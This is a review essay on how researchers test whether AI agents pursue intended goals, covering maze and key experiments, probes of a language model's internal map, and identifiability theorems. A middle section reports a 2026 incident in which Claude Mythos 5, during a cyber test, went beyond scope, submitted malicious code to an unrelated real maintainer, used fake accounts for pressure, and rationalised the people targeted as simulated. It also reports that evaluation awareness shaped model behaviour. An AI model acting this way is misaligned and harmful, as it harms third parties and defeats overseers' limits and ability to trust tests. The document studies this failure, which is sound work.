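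For the key agent, researchers could train a network with two kinds of key, each opening its own kind of chest. They would then retrain one copy on levels without keys, where one kind of chest is already open and entering it loses a point, and retrain another copy the same way with the other kind of chest. With the weights frozen again, both copies would enter a maze that contains only keys. If each copy collected fewer of the keys that open its penalised chests, the network would have connected the keys with what they open. The keys should differ from their chests in colour and shape, or the network might avoid them just because they look like the chests.

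Even then, passing would not prove that the network plans. *Predictive representations* points out that a simpler mechanism, the successor representation, also passes. It stores how much of each outcome an action usually leads to and multiplies this by what the outcome is worth now:

Q(a) = Σₒ M(a, o) R(o),

where M(a, o) is the stored, discounted expectation of outcome o after action a, and R(o) is its current value. If picking up a red key usually leads to a red chest, with M = 0.9, the pick-up is worth 0.9 when the chest earns 1 point and −0.9 when it costs one. A pure habit would store only the 0.9 and keep collecting. But the successor representation also stores its expectations from experience. If a new wall cut the red chest off, M would still be 0.9 until the agent had learned otherwise, so it would go on collecting red keys. A planner that took the wall into account would stop, which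 is why a devaluation test needs a blocked route beside it.

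## Language-model agents: a useless key and a replayed incident

The game-playing agents got their targets from a training reward, and changing an agent's target meant retraining it or editing its activations. A language model can get its target from a sentence in the prompt, so the target can change from reaching the square marked G to writing a poem while the weights stay the same.

The intended target is then whatever the prompt asks for, so researchers know it exactly. The possible proxies are harder to list. In CoinRun, the end wall was an obvious candidate because the coin had always been next to it. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text and from further training on many kinds of task, and an association from any of these could affect what it does in a maze where it has never earned a reward.

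The model also has to work out from the text where it is, where the goal is and where the walls are, and it may get some of this wrong. So a bad move could mean that the model is not pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing the goal but is mistaken about where things are.

### Walking a maze made of text

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate these possibilities in a gridworld. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights that anyone can download. They asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Each prompt showed the whole grid in text characters, with # for a wall, A for the agent and G for the goal. The model reasoned briefly in writing, chose one of four moves and received the updated grid.

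The researchers generated 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares wide, that ranged from completely open to mazes without loops. They ran the model ten times on each. In open grids, every move the model made was a best move, but in mazes without loops only 66.6% were. Open grids are easy because comparing the coordinates of A and G is enough to find a good move. The 66.6% is a modest score, since an agent that only avoided walls would pick the right direction in a corridor about half the time.

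The researchers then changed each grid without making it harder, by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (which turns rows into columns) or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how often the model reached the goal or what share of its moves were the best ones. The researchers conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of a grid.

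This test could easily miss a bias, though. Suppose the model tended to go right, like the CoinRun agent. Since the start and goal positions varied, this tendency would help on some grids and hurt on others. Reflecting every grid would swap the two groups and leave the average score about the same. The perfect score on open grids is better evidence against such a tendency, because the model went whichever way the goal lay.

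The researchers had also planned to hide distant squares until the agent came near them, but they dropped this plan. GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, made the same mistakes. Its written reasoning focused on its current position and neglected its earlier moves. An observer who scored only the moves might have concluded that these models had no goal, when they may just have been bad at keeping track of where they had been.

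### A key with nothing to open

Three more mazes contained a key. In one, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were best moves.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. It made few bad moves, and 75% of those took it closer to the key.

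The last maze had two equally short paths to the goal, with a key on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent that ignored the key and had no other reason to prefer either path would have picked it up at most about half the time. With about 100 runs, chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs in the same mazes without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

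The key therefore attracts the model, but only weakly. When the two paths are equally long, taking the key adds no steps, so this does not conflict with the prompt. The pickups in the maze without a door are stronger evidence if they required extra steps, because the prompt asked for as few steps as possible. The 75% figure is hard to judge without a comparison, since perhaps half of random mistakes would also bring the agent nearer to a key.

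The game agent that hoarded keys had learned to collect them because they opened chests in that game, but GPT-OSS-20B had not learned to collect keys in these mazes. The researchers conjecture that it had picked up a general association between keys and progress in games, and that the stated goal did not fully suppress this association.

The prompt may be a simpler cause. All three mazes used the same prompt, which explains at length how keys and doors work and includes an emphatic reminder that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that applied this reminder carelessly would fetch the key without having any lasting attraction to keys. Deleting the explanation while leaving the key in the grid would show which account is right.

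### Mistaken beliefs and missing goals

To find out what the model took each maze to be, the researchers decoded a map from its activations:

1. They gave the model a grid and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason.
2. They combined the activations with the coordinates of one square and trained a small neural network to predict what was on that square, such as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.
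3. On new grids, they applied this classifier to every square and assembled the results into a map.

They call the result a cognitive map, borrowing Tolman's term. It showed about 70% of the squares correctly. Even in the largest grids, its best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average, although it spread both over neighbouring squares. It was less reliable about walls. In 11-by-11 grids, a simpler, linear classifier got 39.1% of squares right, compared with 75.7% for the small network. The small network may therefore be assembling part of the map itself.

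The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average across the five grid widths, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded one.

Suppose that in the small maze from the first section, the cheese is on E5 and the mouse, standing on C3, goes down. The cheese is four moves away if the mouse goes up and eight if it goes down, so an observer would count the move as evidence that the cheese isn't its target. But if the mouse's own map wrongly shows a wall on D5, going down is the only way to reach the cheese on that map, and the move is evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese with a faulty map. Everitt and colleagues corrected for ability by measuring it on a separate task, whereas the decoded map lets an observer correct at each move for one kind of inability, a wrong picture of the maze.

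How much do the decoded maps explain? For the 15-by-15 grids, the published percentages imply roughly this division of all the model's moves:

| | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the true map | 65.6% | 13.1% |
| Wrong on the true map | 12.8% | 8.5% |

The decoded map tends to be wrong where the model makes wrong moves. Only about 17% of the moves that were right on the true map were wrong on the decoded map, while about 60% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded map. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, a wrong move would seldom be right on the decoded map. Part of the match may come from difficult positions where the model and the classifier both fail, since a corridor offers only one wrong direction and their errors would therefore coincide.

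Overall, though, the decoded map predicts the moves no better than the true map does. In the 15-by-15 grids, 78.5% of moves were right on the decoded map and 78.7% on the true one. In the 7-by-7 grids, the decoded map did clearly worse, at 90.1% against 97.3%. If a model is goal-directed, an exact record of its beliefs should predict its moves better than the true map does. The researchers suggest that the decoded maps lose information because they show only one location for the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true map. Some of that gain is automatic, because extra candidates make more moves count as right.

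The explanation also works least well where the model makes the most mistakes. In grids with few walls, 88.4% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map, but in mazes without loops only 37.4% were. The other 62.6% were wrong on both the decoded map and the real one. The model may have encoded the layout but failed to work out a route, or it may not have been pursuing the goal at that moment. Checking moves against the decoded map cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it accounts for errors in the model's picture of the maze but not for errors in its planning.

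A move that suits the decoded map also does not prove that the model planned. Simply moving towards where the goal seems to be would produce many such moves in grids with few walls, and would often fail in dense mazes, as the model did.

The researchers also looked for plans by training another network to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Before the model began to reason, this network predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1% of cases, but it is easy to beat because routes often go straight for several squares. After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to predict, but long sequences were harder. These signs of a plan are much weaker than the ones Bush and colleagues found in their Sokoban agent.

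### Overwriting the map

In the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, changing one activation was often enough to send the mouse to a place without cheese. The researchers tried a similar edit on GPT-OSS-20B. They took pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, recorded the model's activations on one grid, and wrote them into the model while it processed the other. The two grids in a pair shared no best move, and the model had chosen a best move on each, so a successful edit should have changed its move.

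Overwriting a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Overwriting all the layers at once did change it, but that is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid or copying in its finished answer.

The researchers infer that the information is spread over many layers. The model can also reread the grid in its prompt as it reasons, so a false location written in one place may not last. Either way, the experiment does not confirm that the decoded map causes the moves, so the 57.9% remains a correlation between the model's mistakes and a map produced by an outside classifier.

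### An attack outside the exercise

A model's beliefs are harder to check when it works on an open-ended task, but researchers can still change what it has read and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. An incident in July 2026 gave them a reason to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In the task described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

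*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case. The model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but Anthropic still judged the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

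The model was meant to get the flag by attacking the simulated network, but its apparent target was the flag by any available route. Finding such an indirect route takes flexible skill, so a lack of skill does not explain the failure. However, the model might have sincerely believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, in which case its error would resemble the mouse's mistake in imagining a wall on D5.

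### Replaying the decision

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the decision with different information. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers produced such a summary for the point when the model was about to submit the malicious code, and removed words like "persona" that wrongly implied the target was simulated.

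The researchers then added up to 16 statements to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In one experiment, the model continued the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the results of its actions, so nothing it did could affect anyone. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

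Adding about four statements was enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation and attempts as continuing.

The researchers next added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They find this concerning but note that such limits would normally appear in the prompt, not in a summary. The explicit ban still usually stopped the model, whereas 16 statements from which it could have inferred the same ban did not.

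Other models showed the same gap to a lesser degree. In the main comparison of seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### How newer models differed

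A replay starts with an attack under way, so it tests whether a model abandons a plan, not whether it would form one. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts on a permitted target. The researchers recorded how often a model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider, which was trying to deliver malicious code. When a model stopped earlier, they read its reasoning to find the main reason.

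| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for stopping earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

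Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 reached the last stage, but GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but the attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also describes an increase, found in testing before the model's public release. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were still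 outside the task it had been given.

Anthropic's newer models may have behaved better because later training made them more careful, or because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. In the replays, suspecting a test generally led a model not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

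Anthropic has measured such awareness from its models' internal activity as well as from their writing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes behaviour, which one would need to know to decide between the two causes.

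### Routine, goal or disbelief

Why did Mythos 5 continue an attack that it described as harmful when asked? It may have been following a practised routine for long tasks, in which the next step is to carry out the plan in the summary. It may have registered that the maintainer was real and continued because finishing the task counted for more. Or it may not have accepted, while it was working, that the situation was real. In their simplest forms, these explanations predict different results:

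| Replay | Practised routine | Task goal overrides harm | Disbelief | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 statements that the target is real | Continues | Continues | Stops if the statements convince it | Continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| Explicit ban added | Continues | Stops if the ban counts as part of the task | May stop, since a ban can apply to a simulated target too | Stopped in 22 of 25 runs |
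| Separate question about harm | Can give the right answer, because answering is another skill | Says that the attack would do harm | Says that the target is simulated | Mostly said that it would do harm, after about four statements |

The routine explanation fits the skill reading. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. The model would then have one skill for judging harm and another for completing tasks, with little connection between them. The CoinRun network was similarly divided, since its critic's estimates did not affect the actor's moves. Across the models tested, only 11–57% of the transcripts with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

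But a completely fixed routine would have continued despite the ban. Momentum from an existing plan also doesn't explain the 100 challenges, in which Mythos 5 went from investigating an outsider to attempting an attack in 60% of runs. If there is a routine, it is a general one, such as looking for any route to the flag that no instruction explicitly forbids, and a routine that general is hard to tell apart from a goal.

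An overriding task goal accounts for all three rows of the table. It also fits the mostly practical reasons Mythos 5 gave for stopping. But a model that simply cared more about the flag than about a stranger would not need to argue that the stranger was simulated, as Mythos 5 often did.

Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave about whether the maintainer was real. In the most common, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Mythos 5 also made the circular argument that the target had to be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable and this attack was the only way left.

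A model can reasonably disbelieve what it is told about its environment. In other incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In AISI's replays, the summary told the model the opposite, but the replays were simulations, so a model that noticed this would have been right. However, in the 100 challenges, where the researchers checked for this, Mythos 5 stated in fewer than 10% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it described the services it reached as real more often than as simulated.

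The separate answers do not quite rule out disbelief either, because the model was not working on the attack when it gave them. In the 25 runs with all 16 statements, the researchers also asked it about the maintainer after every turn. The longer Mythos 5 had been working, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore propose a mixture of the last two explanations, which they call motivated reasoning, in which the model tends to reach whatever conclusion makes its current approach acceptable. All the invalid justifications they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and arguments for a false conclusion tend to be bad. The comparison between models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 gave more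 invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when the reasoning behind an action was unsound, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training process.

If they are right, a mistaken belief and a wrong target are not always separate explanations. In the text mazes, a faulty map could explain a wrong move, because nothing suggested that the model had drawn its map to suit the move. In the replays, the task seems to have influenced the belief. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to detect from the activations whether the model is treating someone as real or simulated, and to run it at every step of an attack. If it indicated a real person throughout, a belief that the person was simulated could not explain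 the attack. Researchers would also have to show that changing the activations the classifier reads changes what the model does. The single-layer edits failed to change the model's behavior in this way even for the position of a goal in a 7-by-7 grid.

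## What behaviour under new conditions can and cannot prove

Most of the cases so far rest on the inference that an agent has a goal other than the intended one if it stays competent but goes somewhere else. This inference can be wrong because the agent may have no goal at all, like the replay and the reflex in the first section. The agent may also have the intended goal but a false belief about how to reach it, as Mythos 5 would have had if it sincerely took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Several theorems bear on how far experiments can rule out these possibilities.

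### Working out a reward by experiment

The best support for the inference comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward it pursues. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why behaviour in a single environment does not settle the reward:

- An agent that values all outcomes equally has no reason to prefer any action, so a constant reward fits whatever it does.
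- Rescaling a reward changes no choices. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- The environment may never force a choice between two candidate rewards.

More experiments help with only one problem, the lack of a forced choice, but Langosco and colleagues point out that this is the problem in the coin and cheese cases.

In Amin and Singh's example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y when that adds no steps. The experimenter builds new walls and finds that the agent goes to y instead when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11. If the discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

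Now suppose the experimenter can do more than build walls, and can make any action lead from any square to any other with any probability. Amin and Singh show how to recover the whole reward:

1. Pair up the squares, and in each pair let the agent choose which one to stay on. Pair up the preferred squares again, and repeat until one is left. Find the least preferred square in the same way.
2. On every other square, offer a choice between staying there and a lottery that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
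3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. If the best square counts as 1 and the worst as 0, this square is worth 1 − α.

The small maze from the first section has 16 open squares. Finding the best square takes four experiments, and finding the worst takes four more. The experimenter can then run the lotteries on all the other squares at once. Seven such experiments, each halving the range of α, fix every value to within 0.01, for a total of 15. In general, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of squares and ε is the error one accepts.

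The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment and have a single reward that depends only on the state it reaches. The experimenter must be able to see what the agent would do in every state. When the experimenter can change only the walls, Amin and Singh can guarantee only a nearly optimal choice of mazes, which may still leave some rewards undetermined. In their tests on 10-by-10 grids, the best single-maze method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on a scale up to 10.

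*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists similar assumptions, including perfect generalisation to new environments, and says they are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. They are hardly more likely to hold for the game agents, since moving the coin creates a new situation to which a network may not generalise well.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has a goal. Because a constant reward fits any behaviour, Amin and Singh allow their method to return any answer for an agent that values nothing. Given the moves of the replay, the method might still return a reward.

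### When the agent may be irrational

Some departures from optimal behaviour do little to obscure an agent's reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their choices but choose better actions more often. Such an agent's reward can still be identified, up to a constant, from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments.

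Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns the reward into a policy: p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. A mouse that always walks to the corner fits all of these descriptions:

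- It values the corner and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the corner and plans as badly as possible.
- It values nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward is.

Watching the mouse in more mazes cannot show which description is right, because all three predict the same moves in every maze. Choosing the simplest description does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about human preferences, argue that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity, and that the planner that ignores the reward is among the simplest of all. An observer therefore has to assume something about how rational the agent is, and cannot derive that assumption from behaviour alone.

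For a network that walks to the corner in every maze, the difference between the goal and skill readings may be one of labels. The planner that ignores the reward seems to be a formal version of the skill reading, but any short program that reproduces this network's moves in every maze has to find routes to the corner. The planner would therefore contain a route-finder with the corner as its destination, whereas a list of eight moves is enough to reproduce the replay. What such a program must contain matters more than whether we call the corner part of the reward or part of the planner.

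### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent in an environment where nobody has watched it. They make the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent maximises a utility the observer can measure, and that the agent knows exactly how its decisions turn out in training. The observer is unsure only about the agent's world model, which here includes its beliefs about what would happen if the environment changed.

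Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, two in five patients have good blood pressure. A helps all of these patients, and B helps half of them. Each treatment helps one in three of the other patients. The hospital then gives the system new patients who all take a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose?

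That depends on what the system believes about the three in five patients whose blood pressure is good only because of the drug. They may differ from the others in ways that training never revealed. If the system believes that A would fail all of them and B would help all of them, it expects A to help 2/5 of the patients and B to help 1/5 + 3/5 = 4/5. If it believes the reverse, it expects A to help everyone and B only 1/5. A's expected advantage over B can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Both beliefs fit everything the system did in training, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

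The lowest possible gap in favour of A is

P_A(helped, good) − P_B(helped, good) − (1 − P(good)),

where "good" means good blood pressure and the probabilities come from training. The last term is the share of patients for whom the drug changes something. If 80% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and the treatments worked on them as before, the lowest gap would be 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose A.

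In the original maze experiment, no training level had cheese outside the corner. For the mouse, the formula's last term is 1 and the lowest gap is −1, so its behaviour in training excludes nothing, even if it wants exactly what the designers rewarded. Such a mouse might believe that the corner delivers the reward wherever the cheese is, and it would then walk to the empty corner because of a false belief rather than a wrong goal.

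This distinction may be meaningless for the maze network, which could not discover such a mistake because its weights are frozen and it never receives the reward as an input. The distinction matters more for agents that can discover their mistakes. The agent with the bad guide received its losses as part of its input, and Mythos 5 could read that its target was a real person.

Bellot and colleagues also examine what widens or narrows the range:

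- If the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can rule out no decision at all.
- If the agent has learned how its decisions work in several environments, the range narrows.
- If the agent pursues a proxy, the range widens. Suppose the medical system uses its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure for at least 90% of the patients whom that measure counts as helped. The lowest gap in favour of A that they can guarantee is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 instead of −0.4. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, it is −1.

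This is consistent with Amin and Singh, who let the experimenter watch the agent in each new environment, whereas Bellot and colleagues want a prediction beforehand. An experimenter who moves the cheese sees where the mouse goes, but needs further assumptions to guarantee what it will do after the next, untested change. Evidence other than behaviour can also help, such as the kinds of solution the training method favours or what researchers find in the activations.

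### What reaching many goals requires

An agent that can reach many different goals on request must have learned a good deal about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that receive their goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach C3, then E1", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. A failure rate of δ means that the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

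Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.1 when P is 0.5. In a maze where every move works as intended, P is always 0 or 1, so the error bound is zero and one could recover the map exactly.

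The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. For example, a step on an icy square may sometimes slip. The experimenter asks for either at most k slips in n tries or more than k, and the agent must commit to one of these with its first move. A competent agent commits to the likelier result, so the value of k at which its choice switches shows how often the step slips. This reverses the approach of Amin and Singh's lotteries, which use known odds to work out an unknown reward.

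Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This counts against the crudest versions of the skill reading, because a fixed list of moves or a few reflexes could not reach so many goals. It doesn't exclude a large enough collection of skills, because the theorem concerns only which action the agent takes for each goal and situation, not how it chooses that action. A table listing the right action for every case would contain the same information. But such a table grows quickly, since there are 16⁵, or about a million, ways to name five squares of the small maze to visit in order. A network that handles them all almost certainly uses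 something more compact, and a general route-finder is an obvious candidate.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan. They also prove that the result fails for short-sighted agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If "up" works more often than "right", the agent should choose "up" whether it works 90% of the time or 10%. Its policy therefore can't be used to put useful bounds on any of the probabilities. Much of what a platform-game agent does, such as jumping when a buzzsaw is close, might require only knowing which action is most likely to work.

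The theorem has little bearing on the coin and cheese agents, because they receive no goal as an input and each learned only one task. It fits language-model agents better, because people constantly give them new goals. But it assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and a model working on the open internet does not.

### Goals as causes, descriptions or patterns

Whether a competent agent "had a different goal" also depends on what a goal is. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) look for the goal in the system's internal workings. They call a network an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it does no searching itself; its designer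 did that.

They therefore separate two kinds of objective. The mesa-objective is the one the network's own search uses. The behavioural objective is roughly what the network appears to pursue, or what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. Even a bottle cap, which does no search, has a behavioural objective, such as "behave like a bottle cap". In another example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and then enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects. If it competently goes to the red objects, we learn its behavioural objective, but we can infer a mesa-objective only if we already know that it searches.

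Langosco and colleagues write that their work doesn't demonstrate or address an internal search of this kind, and that goal misgeneralization can happen without one. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied comes closer to such a search, since it forms and evaluates plans. But Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective, or whether search is enough.

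*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives a less demanding account that also treats goals as internal causes. On this account, goals control behaviour and combine with each other and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon without getting injured, and learns that stretching prevents injuries, will start to stretch. The paper also describes a rat whose goal is sometimes to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and sometimes to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat combined these goals, it would plan a new route through all three cheeses, whereas averaging the two routes might take it straight to the big cheese and make it miss both small ones.

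This suggests a test that separates goals from skills better than moving one object does. The maze agents cannot take it because they receive no instructions, but a language model can. GPT-OSS-20B passed a simple version by combining its instruction to reach the goal with the information that a key opens the door.

Dennett's view, on which the agents-and-devices test rests, requires even less: a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict it. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description helps us anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes, whatever they actually believe. By this standard, "its goal is the corner" is true of the maze agent as long as it predicts the agent's path in new mazes better than rival descriptions do. But a description that is useful for one set of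 changes can fail for another, so anyone who adopts this view should say which changes the goal is supposed to cover.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and hold that a goal is nothing more than patterns of behaviour, a view they call goal reductionism. On this view, a trained network has many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and people may or may not find it convenient to summarise them as a goal. They contrast this with goal realism, the view that a goal sits in a separate "slot" and explains the rest of the behaviour. They offer this argument as a fallback in a larger case against predicting AI goals by counting the possible ones. Belrose later commented that readers who already reject such counting need not take a side on goal realism.

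Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot for a goal, because a network that can serve any goal must store much that its current goal doesn't need. They add that even an explicit internal objective may explain little of a system's behaviour. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for N possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With small N, the plans mostly reflect what the language model tends to propose. With very large N, the planner finds plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. The planner is not cleverly working to prevent lawsuits in either case.

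The example shows that the label on an internal objective can be misleading, but it does not show that the objective is irrelevant. We can predict the endless cleaning rather well if we describe the objective as "find a plan that this particular classifier scores low".

The earlier sections also give evidence both for and against the idea that a network has a single slot for its target. Brown and Young's retrained agents did not behave as if they had one. But in the maze network, a false location written into a cheese-tracking channel explains the mouse's path better than a list of its past behaviour would. A language model's prompt works even more like a slot, although the useless key shows that other things also influence the model.

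Reductionism also doesn't settle what an agent will do when its environment changes. Belrose and Pope say an AI's goals are easy to predict from the behaviour in its training data, but acknowledge that it is unclear which patterns will become more influential in unfamiliar situations. In the coin and cheese experiments, the training behaviour fitted both targets equally well. A reductionist can describe what the agents did once the target moved, but could not have predicted it from the training behaviour alone.

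### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard are the most sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they deny that any measurement of goal-directedness is objective. They do not reject such measurements as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions. Four of their arguments bear directly on the experiments here.

The first question is how finely to describe a goal. Does a mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would it still go to the cheese if it could eat it only later? For any goal described by conditions p₁ to pₙ, we can describe a similar one by adding another condition, pₙ₊₁, and there seems to be no way to tell where to stop.

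One reply is that an extra condition matters only if it changes behaviour in some situation, which an experimenter can test. Suppose the objects in training always had the same ten features, and the mouse goes only to objects that have certain ones. There are 1,024 possible sets of required features, but an experimenter can find the right set in ten tests by removing one feature at a time and checking whether the mouse still goes to the object. If no possible test can distinguish two descriptions, they describe the same goal. Abel and Ho make this point about rewards, where different numbers can express the same preferences.

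The reply works only if the goal has a simple form. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained may have used either of two colour channels, so removing one colour would not have shown that it mattered. Nobody can test every condition, which limits how precisely we can state a goal, but we can still find out whether a mouse prefers the cheese to the corner.

Their next case is a maze without cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is after cheese. They add a variant in which a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, every policy scores zero for cheese in the empty maze.

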